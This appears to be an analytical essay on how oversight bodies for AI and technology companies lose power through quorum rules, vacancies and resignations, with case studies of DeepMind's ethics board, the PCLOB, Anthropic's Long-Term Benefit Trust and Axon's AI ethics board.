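A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid. Suppose a committee has five seats and a fixed quorum of three, and three members leave. Even if the two remaining members both think the company's next model is dangerous, they cannot hold a valid vote on it.

If the committee has a halt right, the release goes ahead because the two members can't hold a valid vote to stop it, even if they agree that the model is unsafe. The company has good reason to leave the seats empty, because one new member would restore the quorum. The two critics could then win 2 to 1 even if the new member voted against them.

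If the committee has an approval right, the model can't ship, because two members can't validly approve it either. Power then passes to whoever fills the empty seats. One newcomer who favors the release would restore the quorum but lose the vote 2 to 1. Two would only tie, and three would win 3 to 2. If the two remaining members had favored the release, a single newcomer would have been enough, even one who voted against it.

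### How Delaware counts a quorum

The fixed quorum in this example is a choice. Under Delaware's default rules, a board's quorum is a majority of all its seats, including empty ones. A committee's quorum is a majority of the directors "then serving" on it, so the quorum shrinks as members leave.

| Members still serving, out of five seats | Default quorum for a board | Can the board hold a valid vote? | Default quorum for a committee | Can the committee hold a valid vote? |
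|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Only if all three attend | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | No | 2 | Only if both attend |
| 1 | 3 | No | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 3 | No | None | No |

A company can change both defaults. Unless its charter forbids it, the bylaws can lower a board's quorum to a third of the total seats, so a five-seat board could act with two directors. The charter, the bylaws or a board resolution can set a committee's quorum higher or lower than the default, but never below a third of the members then serving. The five-seat committee therefore loses its quorum after three departures only if one of those documents sets a fixed number.

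The default rule for committees is fairly recent. National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* notes that an amendment added it and asks whether it counts alternates, the directors a board names in advance to stand in for absent committee members. If it does, a committee with two regular members and two alternates needs three people for a quorum instead of two.

In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the sole remaining director on a three-seat board issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that both acts were invalid because the board's quorum was two. The default rule for committees would have let the last member of a three-seat committee act alone, within the powers the board had delegated.

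Under section 223 of the same law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a board's remaining directors can normally fill vacancies, even if there are too few of them for a quorum or only one is left. If they make up less than a majority of the board when they do so, stockholders with at least 10% of the voting stock can ask the court to order an election. Committee members have no equivalent power. Bylaws may let the members at a meeting choose another director to stand in for one who is absent or disqualified, but not to fill a vacancy. The committee has to wait for the full board to do that, and the board may be content to leave the seat empty.

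Under the default rule, the two critics in the example could still use their halt right if both attended and agreed. The same rule is risky when a committee has an approval right. If four of the five members leave and the fifth favors the company, that one person can approve every model, whereas a fixed quorum of three would make the company wait. A committee with both rights, as OpenAI's may have, would therefore need a low quorum for halting a release and a higher, fixed quorum for approving one.

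### The ethics board Google promised DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article that relied mostly on anonymous interviews. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to ensure nobody abused DeepMind's technology. The companies did not confirm this when they announced the sale, and the public learned of it from a leak to The Information, a technology news site.

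Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed, and cited it as one way the company was trying to lead on ethics. But The Guardian reported in January 2017 that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The newspaper had asked both companies repeatedly over three years and received one answer on the record.

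The promise, the confirmation and the secrecy are well documented, but accounts of the board's powers and meetings are less certain because they come from people who were involved or from journalists who spoke to them. *DeepMind and Google* reported that the two companies had signed an agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) that DeepMind created. If that is right, the board had binding power on paper, unlike the advisory council Google announced in 2019.

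Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a meeting of the group at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which other accounts date to 2015. Musk, a member, came away with a low opinion of it. There is no public record of a second meeting. In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor, which would have given Google an ordinary reason not to invite him back, but would not explain a failure to continue without him.

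This looks like a lapse, but outsiders can't be sure. DeepMind may have had fair reasons to keep the membership private, since people might speak more freely about dangerous technology if reporters and lobbyists don't know who they are. But the secrecy also meant that nobody outside could tell whether the board ever met. No public evidence shows that the board tried to stop a project, or that Google let it lapse to avoid a decision.

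It is also unclear who could have enforced the promise. Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could refuse to sell unless Google agreed to an ethics board. Afterwards they worked for Google, and any contract between the two companies was between a parent and its subsidiary. Shareholders who might have cared about a broken promise had already sold their shares. A duty to set up a board also does little to determine how often it must meet or how quickly vacancies must be filled, so Google could have kept its word in 2014 and still ended up with no working board.

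DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google, including a legal structure similar to a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without an agreement. DeepMind's founders had wanted independent oversight, but the Journal reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

Money probably made an agreement difficult. In an article on the Journal's report, TechYes noted that DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and that Google was reportedly pressing it to commercialize its research. DeepMind's work had improved battery life on Android phones and cut energy costs in Google's data centers, but the financial benefit was unclear. TechYes argued that Google couldn't give DeepMind anything like nonprofit status if it wanted a return on its investment, and named ethical oversight as another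 source of conflict. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, and by 2021 they were asking for independence from a parent company that was covering DeepMind's losses.

### A public board without a quorum

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the effect of counterterrorism programs on civil liberties, is a better-documented example, though it lost its quorum through deliberate removals. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It had already lost its quorum once, in 2017, when departures left a single member (The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal*, 2017). In January 2025 the Trump administration removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Under PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), adopted while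 the board still had a quorum, Williams could advise the president and Congress as an individual and approve staff reports on projects begun earlier, but she could not issue reports in the board's name or request a subpoena. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes one such staff report, which largely praised a surveillance power that was up for renewal. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as one member's work. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, alleging that the sole purpose of the firings was to "deny the Board a quorum". A district judge ordered their reinstatement in May 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*), but the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that order in July. It then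 paused the appeal to wait for a Supreme Court case (Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in that case that presidents can fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*), which makes the two men's case much harder. The appeal was still undecided in mid-November, when Hannah James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with them. Even a victory might not restore the quorum, because Felten's right to serve expired in January 2026. With LeBlanc back, the board would have two members, one short of a quorum, unless the president and the Senate filled another seat.

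## Anthropic's trust and the power to change it

Since Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, there have been vacancies both among the trust's five trustee positions and in the seats on Anthropic's board that only the trustees can fill. The board vacancies weakened the trust more, because choosing directors is its main power. But the trust's long-term strength depends on who can change its terms. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, that has probably been the company's seven co-founders acting together with its employees.

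### What the trustees can do

Anthropic wrote an early version of the arrangement, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into investment documents in 2021. In 2023 it set up the trust and created Class T shares for the trust alone to hold. Anthropic merged the trust's original 1,000 shares into one on September 17, 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share earns nothing, but whoever holds it can elect and remove certain directors.

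Anthropic's trust is legally a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose rather than a group of beneficiaries. That purpose matches Anthropic's own, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, someone else must be able to. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither is likely to sue the trustees for being too lenient with Anthropic.

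At first, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and it was to gain a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Since February 2026 it has been able to elect four of seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author. Anthropic's share sale, completed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), left that right in place.

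Trustees who wanted to hold back a model would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could remove a director and elect someone more cautious. If every board seat were filled, four directors would then have to vote for the delay. The new director would owe duties to the company and its mission, and could disagree with the trustees. This process could take weeks, which is too slow to stop a launch that a company can carry out in a day.

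The trustees do have some help acting early. The company must give them advance notice of certain steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch is not among those examples. A separate agreement lets the trustees ask Anthropic for information and resources, but Morley and colleagues write that the company can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable effort.

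Under the S-1, Anthropic's filing for the share sale, the trustees can block important decisions only through directors who agree with them. Some press coverage makes the trust sound stronger than that. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions.

Even the board's role in a release is not explicitly defined. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule sending such decisions to the board. But Delaware law puts a board in charge of the company's business by default, so the directors could choose to make the decision themselves.

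### How trustees choose one another

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also thought the founders' part in choosing them could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

The trustees now fill their own vacancies by majority vote. In 2023 they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first. According to Zinner, the final prospectus requires them to notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Notifying is a lighter duty than consulting, but the unpublished trust agreement may still require both.

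One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors in this role but exempts a "controlled company". According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's power therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance.

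Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. If a majority vote also decides renewals, three of the five could drop the other two within a year. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee for being uncooperative as well as for being inattentive.

The trustees hold no Anthropic shares and receive none of its profits. The company pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Their pay doesn't rise with Anthropic's share price, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a trustee who values the income has a reason to stay on good terms with the colleagues who vote on renewal.

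### Who has served

| Trustee | Known for | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organization RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | By October 2026 |
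| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | By October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Mid-2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

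Christiano's departure in April 2024 left the trust with three trustees for more than a year. Only Shah remains from the first five. Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment in January, but Cuéllar had left by October. Stubbs joined that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), bringing the number of trustees to four. The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

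The trustees' backgrounds have changed too. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI alignment, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair. An economist and a national security specialist may notice dangers that an alignment researcher would miss, but they will probably need outside help to judge a technical claim that a model is safe.

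The trustees were also slow to fill the board seats they controlled. They appear to have gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, but by then they had elected only one director, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, who had joined that May. They added Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025 and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. In April 2026 they appointed a fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but Kreps resigned in May 2026. Between the trust's announcement in 2023 and early October 2026, the directors they had elected therefore outnumbered the others for less than seven weeks.

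Outsiders couldn't easily follow all of this. Anthropic didn't mention in its announcement about Liddell that the trust had chosen him, and loops worked it out by elimination.

loops urged the trustees to get on with filling Kreps's seat, but also pointed to an unpublished "Voting Agreement", to which the trust appears to be a party. That agreement might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, the empty seats could reflect a limit on the trustees' power rather than a lack of effort, though nobody has shown that the agreement contains such a term.

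Anthropic defended the gradual approach in 2023, saying that young companies often work best with few people involved in their governance and that moving in steps would let it correct mistakes in an experimental design. This explains why the trustees had to wait for their rights, but not why they left seats empty once they had those rights. Part of the reason may be that recruiting is difficult, because Anthropic's business affects so many others that a qualified candidate may well have a conflict of interest, as Kreps may have had.

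### The empty seat and the chief executive's tie-break

In October 2026, loops reported a vacancy and a tie-breaking vote, based on the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic had amended in September. The vacancy is consistent with Reuters' account of the S-1, which names Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan in their board roles but no fourth director from the trust.

The tie-break applied only if the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei was a director.

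In a 3–3 split, the one defense left to the trust's directors would have been to prevent a vote by staying away together, since a quorum is four directors by default. That would have stopped the board from approving something, but it wouldn't have stopped management from going ahead with a launch that didn't need the board's approval.

Anthropic replaced this certificate when it went public. The new one may not keep the tie-break, but it appears to contain another constraint. Zinner's chart of the new structure shows that one of the trust's four seats carries "an additional approval requirement". If the trustees need someone else's consent for their fourth director, they can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats. Whoever holds that approval could put the board back where it stood in October by withholding it.

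### Ways to change or end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix it. Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree to it, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large supermajority of stockholders could do it without the trustees.

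The second way is no longer available. Only the third, which Anthropic called a "failsafe", could end the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time, on the theory that the company would later need fewer corrections and the stakes would be higher.

The size of that supermajority is harder to establish. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to check its facts, an earlier certificate set it at 85% of the voting power once the trust's rights had been fully in force for a year. The site also lists 75% of the founders' voting stock as one component of an alternative path. The founders therefore seem to have had a distinct role in the override before they had a special share.

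By September 2026 the certificate no longer contained an override. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. loops concluded that any way of ending the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Morley and colleagues had written that the certificate and the trust agreement used the same amendment rules, so either the documents had diverged or Anthropic had changed the rules.

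The S-1 brought in two new groups of voters, founders and employees. The founders vote through a company they own together. Employees receive a new Class E stock, for which founders are not eligible, that carries votes only on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

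| Document | Changing the trust with its consent | Changing it without its consent |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 design, as Morley and colleagues describe it | Trustees with stockholders, or for a time with directors | A large supermajority of stockholders |
| Earlier certificate, as Longterm Wiki describes it | Not covered | 85% of voting power, or a path that includes 75% of the founders' voting stock |
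| September 2026 certificate, as loops describes it | Trust and supermajorities of several share classes | Nothing in the certificate; perhaps in the trust agreement |
| October 2026 S-1, as Mowshowitz reads it | Not covered | Founders and employees together |

Anthropic had amended the S-1 by early November. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the additions included third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. The final prospectus kept the trust's four seats and the founders' 50.1%, according to Zinner.

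### Counting the founders' votes

The founders' company holds a single share of Class F stock, which has 50.1% of the vote on general matters no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues. Holders of ordinary Class A shares split the other 49.9%. Google, Amazon and other business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

If a change to the trust needs a certain percentage of all these votes and the founders' share counts toward it, the founders would start with 50.1% and need only part of Class A. At a threshold of 85%, they would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A's 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Anyone seeking a change without the founders could collect at most 49.9%, which is less than a simple majority.

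| Share of all votes needed | Can it pass without the founders' share? | Class A support needed if the founders' share votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | No | 33% |
| 75% | No | 50% |
| 85% | No | 70% |

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. About a third of that total is nonvoting shares held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund, so the founders together hold perhaps a seventh of Class A. At the 85% threshold, they would then need about 65% of everyone else's Class A votes. That would be hard to get in a public company, where many small shareholders never vote and an unused vote has the same effect as a no.

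The founders lose control of their share of the vote if most of them can't agree on how to cast it. Those votes then follow the split among Class A holders, so the trust could be amended without a decision by the founders, but only if 85% of the Class A votes favored the change.

All of this assumes that the founders' share counts toward amending the trust, which the cover page of the Anthropic filing does not confirm. According to that page, the share carries 50.1% of the votes on "matters submitted to stockholders generally", including the election of the other directors, but the page does not mention amendments to the trust. Mowshowitz's reading implies that the founders' votes count in some form but aren't enough without the employees.

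If only Class A shares counted, the founders would have much less voting power. They hold a seventh of those shares, just short of the 15% needed to block a vote that requires 85% approval, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

The employees' role may matter more than the percentages. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 but still forced the board to reinstate the chief executive. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on at least some matters, which they could use to restrain founders who had abandoned the company's mission. But the OpenAI case suggests that most employees would side with the executives they work for in a dispute between the trust and Dario Amodei, particularly if the trustees couldn't explain their actions.

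### Protection from investors and from founders

The trust is well protected against outside investors. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the sale but have no general voting rights. In the S-1, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally can't affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". If the founders' share counts toward an override, investors who wanted faster releases couldn't remove the trust unless the founders joined them or deadlocked.

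The trust has much less protection against the founders. They designed it, and there is no sign that they want to weaken it. They could have gone public without it, and its right to elect most of the board limits their control. But an oversight body needs to work even when the people it oversees disagree with it. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve extra votes for the founders, which were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Those votes keep investors from changing the trust, but they may also let the founders change it themselves.

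Nobody knows how the trustees would behave in a serious conflict. No public record shows them removing a director or opposing management over a model, or anyone trying to override them. They have a regular chance to comment publicly, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. A critical commentary would be some evidence of independence and wouldn't require a vote.

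The balance of power will change when the founders leave. Their special share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, but the trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defense against hostile takeovers. But without the founders' 50.1%, Class A holders will have all the general votes. If the trust agreement still allows a supermajority of stockholders to override the trustees, outside investors will be able to form one on their own for the first time since the share sale.

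## When members resign together: Axon and its ethics board

The members of an oversight body can resign together when a company won't listen to them. By doing so they warn outsiders that something is wrong, and the publicity can make the disputed decision more damaging to the company. But the body also loses the people who objected, and the company usually chooses their successors. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces, experienced both effects after nine members of its AI ethics board resigned in June 2022 over a plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools. Axon paused the plan almost at once and announced a new advisory council three months later.

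### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. A complaint also carries more weight when it comes from someone who might leave.

Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organization of its most active critics. One of his examples was Nigeria's state railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and losing their fares had little effect on the railway because it could fall back on public money.

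A company loses even less when an outside ethics adviser quits, because advisers bring in no revenue. Alessandro Acquisti's brief withdrawal from Google's council in 2019 did Google little harm by itself. OpenAI's employees had much more power when they threatened to leave in 2023, since the company couldn't operate without them. For their resignations to have an effect, advisers have to say publicly why they are leaving, or leave in large enough numbers that people ask why.

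Resigning one at a time is a poor way for board members to protest. Suppose eight members of a twelve-member board oppose a project and four support it. If the critics leave singly and their seats stay empty, the fourth departure produces a 4–4 tie. If the company gives each empty seat to a supporter, the second departure produces a 6–6 tie. Either series of departures could pass for ordinary turnover, but eight resignations on one day would clearly be coordinated.

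### A board with influence but no veto

Axon announced its AI ethics board in April 2018. MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* reported that the board was to meet twice a year and that one member, Jeremy Gillula, said its role was advisory and it could not directly affect policy. Police Magazine reported that Axon also promised to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work. An early report by the board described eleven outside members with backgrounds in computer science, law enforcement, privacy and civil liberties.

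The board's best-known success came in 2019, when it concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough for police body cameras and Axon agreed not to use it. Rick Smith, the company's founder and chief executive, said that face matching "raises serious ethical concerns", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

*Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) lists other results. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, supported legislation on license plate readers and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. It also rejected some of the board's advice. This is the members' own account of their influence, but they had little reason to flatter Axon as they resigned.

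### The vote and the announcement

Axon first told the board about an armed drone more than a year before the resignations, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). At that stage, the idea was that police departments would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board worried that police could misuse the drone or use force more often, and that the harm would fall mostly on communities of color. In the spring of 2022, it voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, the members also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

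On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Smith announced that Axon was developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. Barrett (2022) described the design in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*. Schools would keep drones in ceiling housings like smoke detectors, and a remote pilot would launch one when a teacher pressed a panic button. The drone would carry up to four Taser darts and could ram the attacker if the darts failed. Cameras around the building would stream live video.

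The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and it had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University and former chair of the board, said the board's operating principles required Axon to consult the members before going public. "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan," he said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. The members therefore had enough warning to plead with the company, but Axon told them of its decision rather than consulting them as it had promised.

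Smith told the Associated Press he was "catastrophically disappointed" that police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He believed the drone could save lives and rejected the charge that Axon was exploiting the shooting (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). He later said the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation on this as a potential solution."

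His message of June 2 partly supports him. In it he called for a public discussion of how to introduce the drones ethically, but he also declared that Axon was "officially beginning development". Friedman answered that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product, so it had time to hear the board first.

### Nine resignations and a pause

The board criticized the plan publicly, and nine members resigned on June 6. They included Friedman, the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, and Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI. They wrote that they had known their role was only advisory, but had "lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner."

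Most accounts put the board at twelve members, though the Policing Project's press release gives thirteen. Only eight people had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had either supported it or not voted. That member's objection to Smith's announcement went beyond the earlier argument. The school plan was much broader than the pilot, and Axon had skipped the promised consultation.

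Smith announced that Axon was "pausing work on this project". Balsamo dates the announcement to Monday, June 6, and Barrett to June 5. Smith mentioned the members' decision to withdraw in his statement, so he already knew about the resignations. They were probably an important reason for the pause, although the plan had drawn plenty of other criticism by then.

There is no evidence that Axon wanted the resignations. Smith called them "unfortunate" and complained that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Axon also had little to gain from them, because it could already ignore the board. But the public lost a group of specialists who saw Axon's ideas early and were willing to criticize them in print.

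### The successor council

On September 1, 2022, Axon (2022) announced what it calls an independent Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by Regina Holloway, the company's vice president for community impact.

| | AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eleven at first, twelve or thirteen by 2022 | Fifteen on Axon's website, eight in the US and seven in the UK |
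| Background | AI, computer science, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties | Community leaders, restorative justice advocates, academics |
| Leadership | An outside chair | An Axon vice president at the launch |
| Scope | AI and policing technology | A limited number of early-stage products each year |
| Reports | The board's own reports | A council report for 2023, then a broader company report |
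| Power | Advice only | Advice only |

None of the nine who resigned is among the fifteen members named in Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Several of the new members have been in prison or work with people who have, and one became an advocate after her son was shot dead, which gives them knowledge the old board may have lacked. Friedman's board had long urged Axon to treat the community, rather than the police, as its customer, and a council like this is one way to do so. But Axon's biographies describe no computer scientist, so the members may find it harder to challenge claims about a system's accuracy.

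The council exists today. When Axon launched a new body camera in October 2026, it wrote that the council "guides the ethical, inclusive, and accountable design of its products" (Axon, 2026). That is generous, since by Axon's own account the council doesn't review the whole product line. The account doesn't make clear how Axon picks products for review, which matters because the council can't criticize a product, such as a drone, that it isn't shown.

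The council's reports have also become less separate from the company's. Axon described its *2024 Responsible Innovation Report* as an expanded version of the earlier council report, covering the work of the company's own community impact team as well.

A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, complained that the council had replaced both the ethics board and the community coalition, and that Smith had not committed to following the council's advice. He had not committed to following the ethics board's advice either.

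In 2023 The Markup found that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports and recommendations from its website. Their old web address led to Smith's letter about the pause. Axon also declined to let journalists interview the new members. The Policing Project, which Friedman founded, has kept at least one of the old reports online. A timeline in Axon's *2025 Responsibility Report* (2025) lists the creation of both bodies but not the resignations.

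### Whether the drone project stopped

Axon paused the project but did not abandon the idea. In April 2023, ten months after the resignations, it said it saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" payloads over a longer period. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots whose products include one that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. In September a spokesperson confirmed that Axon was still exploring a Taser drone, but said the work was at an early stage and no product was for sale.

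The spokesperson also said that interest was highest in "areas of public safety" where the drone could save the lives of officers and the public. This use sounds closer to the police drone the board had voted against than to the school drone that caused the resignations. Axon didn't answer directly when asked whether the new council was advising on the project.

Axon has moved further into drones since then. In its 2025 report, the company says it is exploring remotely operated aircraft and ground robots, and that its robots never decide by themselves to use force. In November 2026, Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the US and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*). The two companies had rejected an outright acquisition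 (Page, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*). The partnership centers on drones sent to emergencies ahead of officers, and the investment does not in itself mean that Axon is arming them.

No public evidence shows that Axon has sold a Taser drone. The resignations seem to have ended its campaign to put the drones in schools and delayed the wider project by at least some months. How much of the longer delay they caused is unknown. Friedman estimated that the product was years away in any case, and Axon may have found it hard to build.

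Axon's advisers could embarrass the company, but they had no influence over its competitors, and schools got a similar product from one of them. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, is supplying drones with pepper spray and strobe lights to schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia for the current school year, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*. Its pilots fly them remotely at up to 50 miles per hour. Roebuck (2026) reported in *Could drones stop a school shooter?* that the company aims to reach an attacker at Deltona High School in Florida within 15 seconds.

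The former members kept trying to influence the debate, and in January 2023 they published a report recommending accuracy and safety standards, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision before any drone uses force. They warned that people who see their targets only as figures on a screen may use force more readily. Hirschman had pointed out that people often can't fully leave an organization whose actions affect everyone. For example, a parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among the public school's graduates. Likewise, an adviser who quits Axon still lives in a country that Axon's customers police. Axon's present rule on human control matches one of the report's recommendations, but it can't be credited to the report because the 2022 plan already included a human pilot.

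### Facial recognition returns

In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognize faces. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called it a limited trial. About 50 officers took part, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. The software compared faces with a list of 6,341 people the police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and another of 724 people wanted on serious warrants. Officers did not see the matches, and others analyzed them later at the station.

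Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. Axon admitted that distance, lighting and angle still affect accuracy, and that the effect can be greater for darker-skinned people. It said a human reviews every match. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations so that outsiders could judge whether it had solved the problems his board had identified. He supported a pilot in principle but thought this one lacked transparency: "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they’re just going ahead."

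Others objected to the surveillance itself. The law professor Gideon Christian wrote in an opinion piece quoted by Biometric Update that anyone who walks past a participating officer may be scanned without knowing it. Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), thought the program was probably the riskiest of its kind she had seen in Canada.

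Axon (2025) wrote that it was proceeding "with insights from our Ethics & Equity Advisory Council", which could mean that the council supported the trial, seriously objected to it or took a position in between. The old board might not have stopped the trial either. Axon had never promised to give up research on facial recognition, and better accuracy is a fair reason to reopen a decision made partly because accuracy was poor. But the public could read the board's reasoning alongside the company's decision in 2019, whereas Friedman had to ask for the evidence through a reporter in 2025.

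### Directors who leave unexpectedly

As with co-option, the nearest research on resignations concerns company directors.

*Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz, examines independent directors who unexpectedly left US public companies. After these departures, the companies had worse share returns and operating results and made worse acquisitions. They were also more likely to restate their accounts or face shareholder lawsuits. Share prices fell when the departures became public, which suggests that investors saw them as a warning.

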